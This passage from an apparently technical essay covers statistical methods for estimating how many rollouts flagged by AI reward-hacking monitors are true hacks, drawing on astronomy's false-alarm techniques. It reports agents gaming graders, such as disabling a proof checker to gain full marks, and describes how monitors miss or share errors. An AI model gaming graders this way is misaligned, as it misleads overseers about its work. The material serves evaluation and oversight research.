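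Astronomers use that delay to make data without signals. They shift one detector's record by much more than the delay and run the search again. A real wave no longer lines up across the two records, so any match between them is a coincidence of noise. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the methods paper for the latest catalogue from the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, describes the procedure for one search program, cWB. Repeating the analysis with many different shifts produced the equivalent of about 1,000 years of noise. A candidate's false-alarm rate is the rate at which this noise produces events that rank at least as high.

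The amount of noise limits how low a false-alarm rate cWB can report. The lowest rates it reports are about one false alarm in 800 or 900 years. The loudest signal ever recorded, GW250114_082203, has a rate this low, but so do many much weaker signals.

Shifted data match the real noise only under certain conditions:

- **The detectors' noise must be independent.** A disturbance that reached both sites at once would look like a signal in the real data and disappear from the shifted data.
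- **Signals must be rare.** A real wave stays in each detector's record after the shift and can pair up with a glitch. Detectable signals arrive only a few times a week, so this has little effect.
- **The noise must be stable.** It changes over time, so cWB usually compares each candidate with noise from the surrounding week or two.
- **At least two detectors must be running.** With only one, there is nothing to shift.

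When only one detector is running, some programs fit an exponential curve to its noise and extend the curve to the candidate's score. This has the same weakness as extending a fitted null into the tail. Only the Washington detector was observing when the candidate GW240420_175625 arrived. PyCBC estimated a false-alarm rate of one in 13 years and a 98% probability that the candidate was real, while GstLAL estimated 350 false alarms a year and a 2% probability.

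### From a noise rate to a probability

The catalogue also gives the probability that each candidate is real, which is one minus the local false discovery rate, with noise events as the null group. The astronomers measure the null distribution from noise, so they don't have to infer it from the centre of a histogram. They get the distribution of ranks for real signals by adding simulated mergers to the data and running the search on them.

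The calculation also requires the rates at which signals and noise events occur. Farr and colleagues, in *Counting And Confusion* (2013), estimated both rates together from all the events, weak and strong. They compared this with choosing a high threshold and counting every event above it as real. This simpler method worked about as well when the threshold excluded every noise event, but an astronomer would need to know which events were noise to choose that threshold. With a lower threshold, even one that required events to have a 99% probability of being real, the method performed poorly because it counted noise as signal.

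In the latest catalogue, a candidate with a false-alarm rate of one a year usually has an 85% to 95% probability of being a real signal. The probability is this high because the searches find more than a hundred probable signals a year.

The probability also depends on which mergers the astronomers simulate. Most of the programs use masses and spins based on earlier detections, so their probabilities are less certain for a merger unlike any seen before.

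### How pure is the catalogue?

The collaborations' *GWTC-5.0* (2026) lists 390 candidates to which at least one program assigns a probability above 50% of being real. Of these, 161 are new, from observations between April 2024 and January 2025. The catalogue also gives the expected purity, the same quantity as the true-hack share, for two groups of candidates from the same period. It is about 88% for the 104 with a false-alarm rate below one a year, and 1.9%, or about 32 real signals, for the 1,725 that no program rates above 50%.

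The 88% is lower than expected from the false-alarm rates. Four programs that each produce one false alarm a year would together produce only about three in that period, which would make the 104 candidates about 97% pure. The estimate is probably lower because it uses every program's probabilities, and the programs often disagree. Only 53 of the 161 candidates had a probability above 50% in all four programs, partly because cWB analysed data from only the two LIGO detectors. Another 49 passed in only one program. A list that accepts candidates from any of several programs also collects all their false alarms, as would a list of rollouts flagged by any of several monitors.

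The public alerts allow a rough check of the noise estimates. During the 293-day run, the programs issued 114 high-significance alerts, with a threshold meant to let through at most one false alarm every 30 days. That allows about ten false alarms, so about 91% of the alerts should have been real. The astronomers retracted nine. When they reanalysed the run with more complete data, at least five more looked like noise, so at most 88% were real. Fourteen false alarms are within the range of chance if the true average is ten.

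The reanalysis used much the same programs, so it is not a fully independent test. Telescopes could in principle confirm a merger by detecting its light. But all the new candidates in the purer group appear to be pairs of black holes, which aren't expected to give off much light, and nobody has reported a convincing match. Closer inspection can still expose an error. The previous catalogue, *GWTC-4.0* (2025), marks one listed candidate as showing evidence of instrumental origin.

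### The candidate that looked certain

On 22 April 2024, twelve days into the run, GstLAL found a candidate named S240422ed. Its false-alarm rate was less than one in 100,000 years, and the first classification gave a probability above 99% that a black hole had merged with a neutron star. Such a merger can throw out debris that glows as a kilonova, so astronomers around the world began looking for one.

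According to *Limits on the Ejecta Mass During the Search for Kilonovae* (2025), the follow-up of S240422ed was the most intensive of the observing run up to then. It produced 46 possible counterparts, none of them confirmed. As part of this effort, a team used the Subaru telescope to observe 206 galaxies over two nights and found five candidates, none of which looked like the kilonova seen in 2017 (*J-GEM near-infrared follow-up observations of the gravitational wave event S240422ed*, 2025). Two months after the alert, the collaborations put the probability that S240422ed was not a real merger at 93%. Its false-alarm rate had risen to about one in 35 days.

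The error came from having too little noise that resembled the candidate. GstLAL records how loud each noise event is and how badly its shape fits a merger, then simulates coincidences from those records instead of shifting the data in time. An alert can use only the noise collected so far, and in April very little of it had the candidate's combination of loudness and shape. As the run went on, similar noise events appeared, and the estimate changed. With a more accurate background, the reanalysis also downgraded three other GstLAL alerts.

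The predicted total number of false alarms was roughly right, even though the rate for this candidate was wrong by a factor of a million. Astronomers need only enough noise above the threshold to predict the total, but judging a single candidate takes much more data because they need enough noise that resembles it. Likewise, an estimate of the true-hack share could be sound while the local rate for an unusual rollout is badly wrong.

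### Planets in upside-down data

NASA's Kepler telescope looked for planets by measuring the dip in a star's brightness when a planet crosses in front of it. A single telescope has no second record to shift, so Thompson and colleagues, who published the mission's final catalogue in 2018, removed the planets' signals in two other ways. They turned the brightness records upside down, so that dips became bumps, which the search ignores. They also cut the records into blocks and rearranged them, so that a planet's dips no longer came at regular intervals. Almost everything the search found in the altered records was a false alarm.

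They used these false alarms to test the program that separates likely planets from noise. Suppose that the program rejects a fraction E of them. For every false alarm it rejects in the real data, (1 − E)/E others should get through, so

reliability = 1 − (number rejected / number accepted) × (1 − E)/E.

If E is 99% and the program rejects 3,000 detections and accepts 60, about 30 of the 60 should be false.

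The catalogue's reliability is above 98% for planets that orbit in less than 100 days. For weak signals with orbits of 200 to 500 days, it is about 37% across all stars and 50% for stars broadly similar to the Sun. A single figure for the whole catalogue would not have shown how low reliability is in the group that includes the most Earth-like planets.

Turning the data upside down works only if noise produces bumps and dips equally often, which isn't true for some stars. In certain pairs of stars, for example, the gravity of one briefly magnifies the light of the other, and this real brightening looks like a planet once inverted. The researchers removed such stars from the test data. Rearranging the blocks can destroy regular patterns in the noise. Kepler's camera produced false dips that recurred about once a year, when a star returned to the same part of the camera. The researchers therefore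 moved whole years at a time, which kept that pattern largely intact.

These measurements cast doubt on a well-known planet. In 2015 astronomers announced that they had confirmed Kepler-452b, which seemed to orbit a Sun-like star every 385 days, with more than 99% confidence. Mullally and colleagues argued in 2018 that Kepler's noise produces too many similar signals for anyone to rule out a false alarm with that much confidence. They concluded that Kepler-452b should be considered a candidate again until someone detects it independently.

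### Counting holes in radio images

Radio astronomers can estimate how many of their detections are false from the same image they search for galaxies. Noise in a radio image fluctuates above and below zero, while a source of radio waves adds only positive brightness. Astronomers can therefore count the negative spots to estimate how many positive spots of the same strength are noise, as in the mirror estimate of Xiang and colleagues.

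Serra, Jurek and Flöer extended this method to individual detections in 2012. They compared the numbers of positive and negative detections with similar properties, such as brightness and size. If there are P positive and N negative detections of one kind, the probability that a positive one is real is (P − N)/P. The negative detections come from the same image, so they reflect that instrument's noise on that day. Observing the same area for longer directly checks the result, because real sources remain while noise peaks fade.

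The method fails where the noise isn't symmetric or where real signals are negative. Cold hydrogen in front of a bright radio source absorbs some of the source's light and leaves a real negative spot, which makes the estimate of false detections too high. Small calibration errors leave rings around bright sources, and the rings' positive and negative parts don't always match. A faint spot beside a bright galaxy can therefore be false even when the rest of the image has almost no negative detections.

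## How much do a known-clean reference set or a few labels add?

Checking 100 of the 313 flagged rollouts in the monitor example would give the share of true hacks to within about 6.5 percentage points, without assuming anything about how honest rollouts score. Comparing the batch with rollouts known to be honest can give similar precision, but it requires about 10,000 honest rollouts that closely resemble the batch. An evaluator who knows the monitor's error rates can also use them to correct the flag rate, but when hacks are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate makes the estimate badly wrong.

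### Where clean rollouts come from

Astronomers create signal-free data by shifting clocks or turning records upside down. To get a similar clean reference set, an evaluator could run the same model on tasks with the loophole closed, or use rollouts from before reinforcement learning taught the model to hack.

Closing every loophole is hard. *BenchShield* traces 419 episodes of reward hacking in public agent runs and works out which episodes each of six common security measures would have prevented. Running the grader in a separate environment was the most effective measure, and for four of the seven kinds of loophole it closed the loophole on 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. Two kinds remained open under all six measures: graders that treat a failed check as a pass, and graders whose tests don't show that the agent did the intended task. In one theorem-proving task, the agent submitted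 a file that switched off part of the proof checker. The grader ran in a separate environment, but it rebuilt the project from that file and gave full marks.

Agents also try hacks that can't work. The annotators could not classify what made 43% of the episodes possible, and about half of their notes on these episodes describe an agent relying on a weakness that the grader didn't have. If failed attempts count as hacks, hacks can occur even in a task with no loopholes.

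A few hacks left in the reference set usually make the estimate too cautious. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that this happens when the leftover cases score higher than the clean ones, and the error can reverse when they score lower. In the monitor example, if 1% of the reference rollouts were hacks like those in the batch, the evaluator would expect 141 false alarms instead of 60 and estimate the true-hack share at 55% instead of 81%. If the share were 0.09%, the Qwen model's hack rate before it was trained with a loophole, the estimate would be 78%.

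### Ranking rollouts against clean ones

The earlier z-values came from the ranking p = (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean rollouts and k is the number of them that score at least as high as the new one. This ranking is called a conformal p-value. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) worked out what it guarantees when an evaluator tests many cases against one reference set. The evaluator has to fix the monitor and its prompt before looking at any of these rollouts.

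If the new rollout is honest and comes from the same source as the clean ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 rollouts. The chance that p is 1% or less is therefore at most 1%, whatever the shape of the score distribution, even if it has heavy tails. Ties only make the p-values more conservative.

All the p-values depend on the same clean reference rollouts, so they are slightly correlated. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule still keeps the average false discovery rate within its limit. But the correlation invalidates some other tests, such as Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values to test whether a batch contains any hacks. At its usual setting, Fisher's method should give a false alarm on 5% of hack-free batches, but the rate is about 20% when there are three times as many new rollouts as clean reference rollouts.

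The guarantee is also an average over many possible reference sets, and the evaluator has only one. With 100 clean rollouts, a cut-off of p = 10% could easily flag more than 15% of the honest rollouts. High thresholds need far more clean rollouts, because few of them score that high. In the monitor example, about 6 in every 1,000 clean rollouts score 3 or more. Scaling up that rate gives the correct 60 false alarms, but a reference set of 1,000 could easily have contained 4 or 9 such rollouts instead of 6, so the 95% margin of error on the true-hack share is about 16 percentage points either way. With 10,000 clean rollouts, the margin is about 7 points.

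*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the false discovery proportion in the single batch the evaluator has. When honest rollouts are ranked against clean ones, the pattern of ranks depends only on how many there are of each, so the method can simulate it with random numbers. It simulates many batches and finds a curve that stays above the number of low p-values in, say, 90% of them. Dividing the curve by the actual number of flags gives the bound.

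The bound holds at every threshold simultaneously, so the evaluator can choose the threshold after seeing the results. Song and colleagues also tighten it by using the fact that if a lower threshold adds ten flags, it can add at most ten false alarms. For a single threshold of 3 chosen in advance, suppose 6 of 1,000 clean rollouts score 3 or more. Then, with 90% confidence, the monitor example has at most about 107 false alarms, so at least 66% of the flags are true hacks.

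### When clean rollouts don't match the batch

Conformal p-values require the clean rollouts and the batch's honest rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled the two groups together, the scores would not help separate them.

A known-clean reference set can give the wrong false-alarm rate if the tasks change. In one of Kezendirane's tests, the Gemini monitor flagged 3 of 35 honest failures by a real agent. With the same prompt and the same kind of evidence, it flagged 7 of 25 honest failures that followed a script. The samples are small, but using the scripted failures as the reference set could have made the estimated false-alarm rate for the real agent about three times too high.

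The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of successes and failures. The Llama monitor flags 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of the clean tasks but only 30% of the real ones. The false-alarm rate would then be 36% on the clean tasks and 44% on the real ones.

Closing a loophole can itself change that mix. A model may hack mainly on the tasks it finds hardest. Once the loophole is gone, it has to attempt those tasks honestly and will often fail. Struggling rollouts then make up a larger share of the reference set than of the honest part of the batch, so estimates based on the reference set overstate the number of false alarms.

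Using an earlier version of the model keeps the tasks the same but changes the agent. Reinforcement learning can alter how long a model's answers are, how it comments its code and how often it edits tests for good reasons. The error can be large. In one training run, Wong and colleagues' deception probe flagged about six times as many honest responses as its threshold was meant to allow.

An evaluator can partly test for a mismatch by comparing the centre of the batch's scores with the centre of the clean scores. The two should be close if hacks are rare. With 1,000 clean rollouts, a shift of 0.38 in the monitor example would be about ten standard errors, so it would be easy to detect. A mismatch is a good reason not to use the reference set, but a match at the centre doesn't prove that the upper tails match.

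### Could decoy loopholes work?

An evaluator could plant fake loopholes in tasks, much as protein scientists add decoy sequences to estimate false matches, but the loopholes would measure the monitor's detection rate rather than its false alarms. An agent that tries a fake loophole is attempting a hack, so a flag on that rollout is correct.

A closer equivalent would be to mislead the monitor instead of the agent. The evaluator could give the monitor a list of loopholes, half of which don't exist in the task, and ask which ones the agent used. Every report of a nonexistent loophole would be an error. The Llama monitor made this kind of error when it described order removals that never happened.

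For the count to be useful, a false report would have to be equally likely to name a real loophole or a fake one, which seems doubtful. An agent that reads a project's history for a legitimate reason may look as if it is copying the answer from there, but it won't look as if it is using a loophole unrelated to its actions. The count would therefore miss many of the false alarms that matter, though it might still give a lower bound on the number of false alarms.

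### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. With prevalence π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the monitor flags this fraction of rollouts:

g = πd + (1 − π)f.

Solving for π gives

π = (g − f)/(d − f),

and the true-hack share is πd/g.

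The hypothetical monitor flags 3.13% of rollouts, with a detection rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.62%. The prevalence of hacks among all rollouts is therefore (3.13 − 0.62)/(84.1 − 0.62), or 3.0%, and 81% of flagged rollouts are true hacks. The table shows what happens if the evaluator uses the wrong error rates.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed detection rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated true-hack share |
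|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62% (correct) | 84% (correct) | 3.0% | 81% |
| 0.62% | 70% | 3.6% | 81% |
| 0.3% | 84% | 3.4% | 91% |
| 1.0% | 84% | 2.6% | 69% |
| 1.5% | 84% | 2.0% | 53% |

The detection rate affects the estimated prevalence but hardly affects the estimated share of true hacks among flagged rollouts. The false-alarm rate affects both, and an error of less than one percentage point in that rate lowers the estimated share from 81% to 53%.

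*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where LLMs label a daily sample of posts to estimate how often users see forbidden content. If 0.1% of views are violations and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the violations it reports are false. Missed violations matter less, because catching only 90% of them lowers the estimate by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

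Estimating such a small false-alarm rate takes many labelled honest rollouts. Suppose the evaluator measures the monitor's error rates on 100 known hacks and 1,000 known honest rollouts. In the monitor example, the estimated prevalence would be 3.0%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the true prevalence were 0.3%, the standard error would still be about 0.3 points, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model hacks at all. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance in that case comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

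The error rates must also come from rollouts similar to those in the batch being estimated. An evaluator who applied the rates of METR's best monitor (87% detection, 5% false alarms) to a batch with 3.13% of its rollouts flagged would get a prevalence of −2.3%. A negative prevalence is impossible, so the evaluator could see the mistake, but a less extreme mismatch would give a wrong answer that looks plausible.

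### A few labels and many judgements

Several methods combine a small set of human labels with an LLM judge's verdicts on a much larger set. The simplest, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's flag rate over the whole batch and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels (human minus judge) on a random sample. If the judge flags 3.13% of the batch, and the human hack rate in the sample is 0.13 percentage points lower than the judge's, the estimate is 3.0%.

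This works even with a poor judge, because the sample measures the judge's net error. In the monitor example, 1,000 random labels alone would estimate the prevalence with a standard error of 0.54 points. Adding the monitor's flags on all 10,000 rollouts reduces the standard error to 0.37 points, about what 2,100 labels would give without the monitor.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They estimate the judge's error rates from human labels and use them to convert the limit on failures into a limit on the flag rate. For the invented monitor, a 5% limit on hacks becomes a 4.8% limit on flags. The model passes only if its flag rate is below the converted limit by a margin that allows for errors in all the estimates. In their simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, every practical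 method did worse than the same test with known error rates. Having to estimate the judge's error rates from labels therefore limits how much its verdicts can add.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together by finding the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. It keeps each error rate within a range calculated from the human labels, which prevents implausible values when labels are scarce. This can add some bias but makes the estimate more stable. The method's mean squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that handles confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced the error by up to 30% compared with the best alternative.

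These gains are modest, and the methods are harder to use when hacks are rare. At 3% prevalence, a random sample of 100 rollouts contains about three hacks, too few to estimate the detection rate well. Labeling rollouts at random is also an inefficient way to estimate the share of true hacks among flagged rollouts, since only about 31 of every 1,000 labels would fall on flagged ones.

### Auditing the flags

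To estimate the true-hack share directly, the evaluator can draw flagged rollouts at random and have people label them. If the sample contains n of the F flags and a fraction s of it are hacks, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n) × √((F − n)/(F − 1)).

With 313 flags, 100 labels and a share near 80%, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.040 × 0.826, or 6.5 percentage points. The factor of 0.826 narrows the margin because the labeled sample covers about a third of the flags.

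| Flags labelled, out of 313 | 95% margin at a share of 80% |
|---|---|
| 25 | 15 points |
| 50 | 10 points |
| 100 | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 3.3 points |
| 313 | 0 |

The formula doesn't use a null distribution or error rates. Correlation between rollouts doesn't matter either, because the share in this batch is a fixed number and only the draw is random. A longer list hardly increases the number of labels needed. With 100,000 flags, 100 labels still give a margin of 7.8 points. But the draw has to be random, because if reviewers start with the highest scores or the most interesting explanations, the estimate will usually be too high.

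An audit of flags can't find the hacks that the monitor missed. The monitor example has 48 hacks among 9,687 unflagged rollouts, so a random sample of 100 unflagged rollouts would contain no hacks about 60% of the time. Dobi and colleagues deal with rare violations by sampling posts with higher risk scores more often, then weighting each sampled post by one divided by its chance of selection. The weights keep the estimate close to unbiased even if the risk scores are poor. In production, sampling this way put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. But in a simulation where sampling depended very strongly on the score, a few posts with huge weights dominated the result, and the interval was nearly three times as wide as with a moderate setting.

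### When the reviewers are wrong

More labels don't correct mistakes that reviewers make consistently. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the true hacks among the flags but also confirm 10% of the false alarms. They would estimate a true share of 81% as 79%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but a true share of 15% as 23%. The evaluator can correct for this with the Rogan-Gladen formula if a more careful team rechecks some of the labels.

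Using several reviewers helps somewhat. In two policy areas at Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers found about 3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, with a false-positive rate 1 to 2 points lower. For *BenchShield*, three annotators reviewed every rollout independently before resolving disagreements.

The evidence reviewers see may matter more than the number of reviewers. The *BenchShield* annotators could judge some attempts only because records of the reward and the grader's output were still available. An automated analysis with access to such records did far better than the LLM judge that had little more than the transcript. The analysis was right in 96% of the cases it decided, but it left 18 of 144 undecided.

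Hiding the monitor's explanation until the reviewer has decided also seems wise, because a hurried reviewer might accept a false one. Mixing some unflagged rollouts into the sample would stop reviewers from assuming that every case is suspicious.

### Checking the local rate

An audit can also test the local false discovery rate if the evaluator divides the flags by score. The table divides the flags in the monitor example this way and compares the predictions of the theoretical null, N(0, 1), with those of the correct null, N(0, 1.2²).

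| Score | Flags | False alarms expected in 25 labels, theoretical null | False alarms expected in 25 labels, correct null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0–3.5 | 88 | 3 | 12 |
| 3.5–4.0 | 70 | 1 | 5 |
| 4.0 or more | 154 | 0 | 1 |

If reviewers find 12 false alarms among 25 flags in the lowest bin, the theoretical null is clearly wrong. Most of the difference between the two nulls is just above the threshold, so labels there are the most useful for choosing between them. Labeling 25 flags with scores above 4 would hardly distinguish the two.

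These 75 labels also give an estimate of the overall share, which is the average of the three bins' shares, weighted by the number of flags in each bin. The margin is about 6 points, slightly smaller than with 100 labels drawn from the whole list, because flags in the same bin are more alike.

### Using several monitors and no labels

Latent-class models are meant to estimate the prevalence of hacks and the monitors' error rates from the pattern of agreement between monitors. The basic version assumes that monitors err independently, so once we know whether a rollout is a hack, one monitor's verdict doesn't help predict another's.

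With three monitors that each answer yes or no, there are seven unknowns: the prevalence, three detection rates and three false-alarm rates. The verdicts can form eight patterns, from three noes to three yeses. The pattern frequencies must add up to 100%, so seven are independent, just enough to solve for the unknowns. Two monitors give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

When monitors share mistakes, the method gives wrong estimates and the fit shows no sign of it. Suppose three monitors each catch 90% of the 300 hacks in a batch of 10,000 and wrongly flag 2% of the honest rollouts, all independently. Now suppose 100 further honest rollouts look so suspicious that all three monitors flag them. The model still fits the frequencies of the eight possible flag combinations perfectly, but it estimates the prevalence at 4.0% instead of 3.0%. It also estimates that nearly 100%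 of the 319 rollouts flagged by all three monitors are hacks, when only 69% are.

Some evidence suggests that monitors share mistakes of this kind. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that LLM detectors unanimously flagged 3.5% of benign rollouts, and interprets this low figure as a sign of consistency. The figure is high for a latent-class model, however, because if three detectors made independent errors, each would have to flag about a third of all benign rollouts to agree that often. With more detectors, each would have to flag even more. Some of those rollouts could also be mislabeled hacks.

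Monitors can also miss the same hacks, even when they work in different ways. Kezendirane's rule-based check and the Gemini monitor both missed all 25 reports padded with extra orders. A latent-class model can't count hacks that every monitor labels honest, so its prevalence estimate would be too low.

The Llama monitor caught those 25 reports, so not all errors are shared. In one policy area at Pinterest, two of three LLM judgements tied for the lowest false-positive rate. A majority vote of all three matched that rate and found more violations than either of the two. Voting can therefore improve a monitor, but a latent-class model needs nearly all errors to be independent, and the evaluator can't confirm that without labels.

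| Method | What it needs | What it estimates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference set | Thousands of honest rollouts that match the batch | False alarms above any threshold, and so the true-hack share | Different tasks or a different model change the honest scores |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | The flag rate and both error rates | Prevalence, then the true-hack share | At low prevalence, a small error in the false-alarm rate dominates |
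| Human labels combined with a judge | Labels on a random sample of all rollouts, and a judge's verdict on every rollout | Prevalence | The sample contains too few hacks |
| Random audit of flags | Labels on about 100 flags | The true-hack share in this batch | Reviewers make mistakes, and missed hacks stay hidden |
| Audit by score | About 25 labels in each score range | The local false discovery rate and the true-hack share | Ranges with few flags or labels give vague answers |
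| Latent-class model | At least three monitors with independent errors | Prevalence, error rates and the true-hack share | Monitors make the same mistakes |
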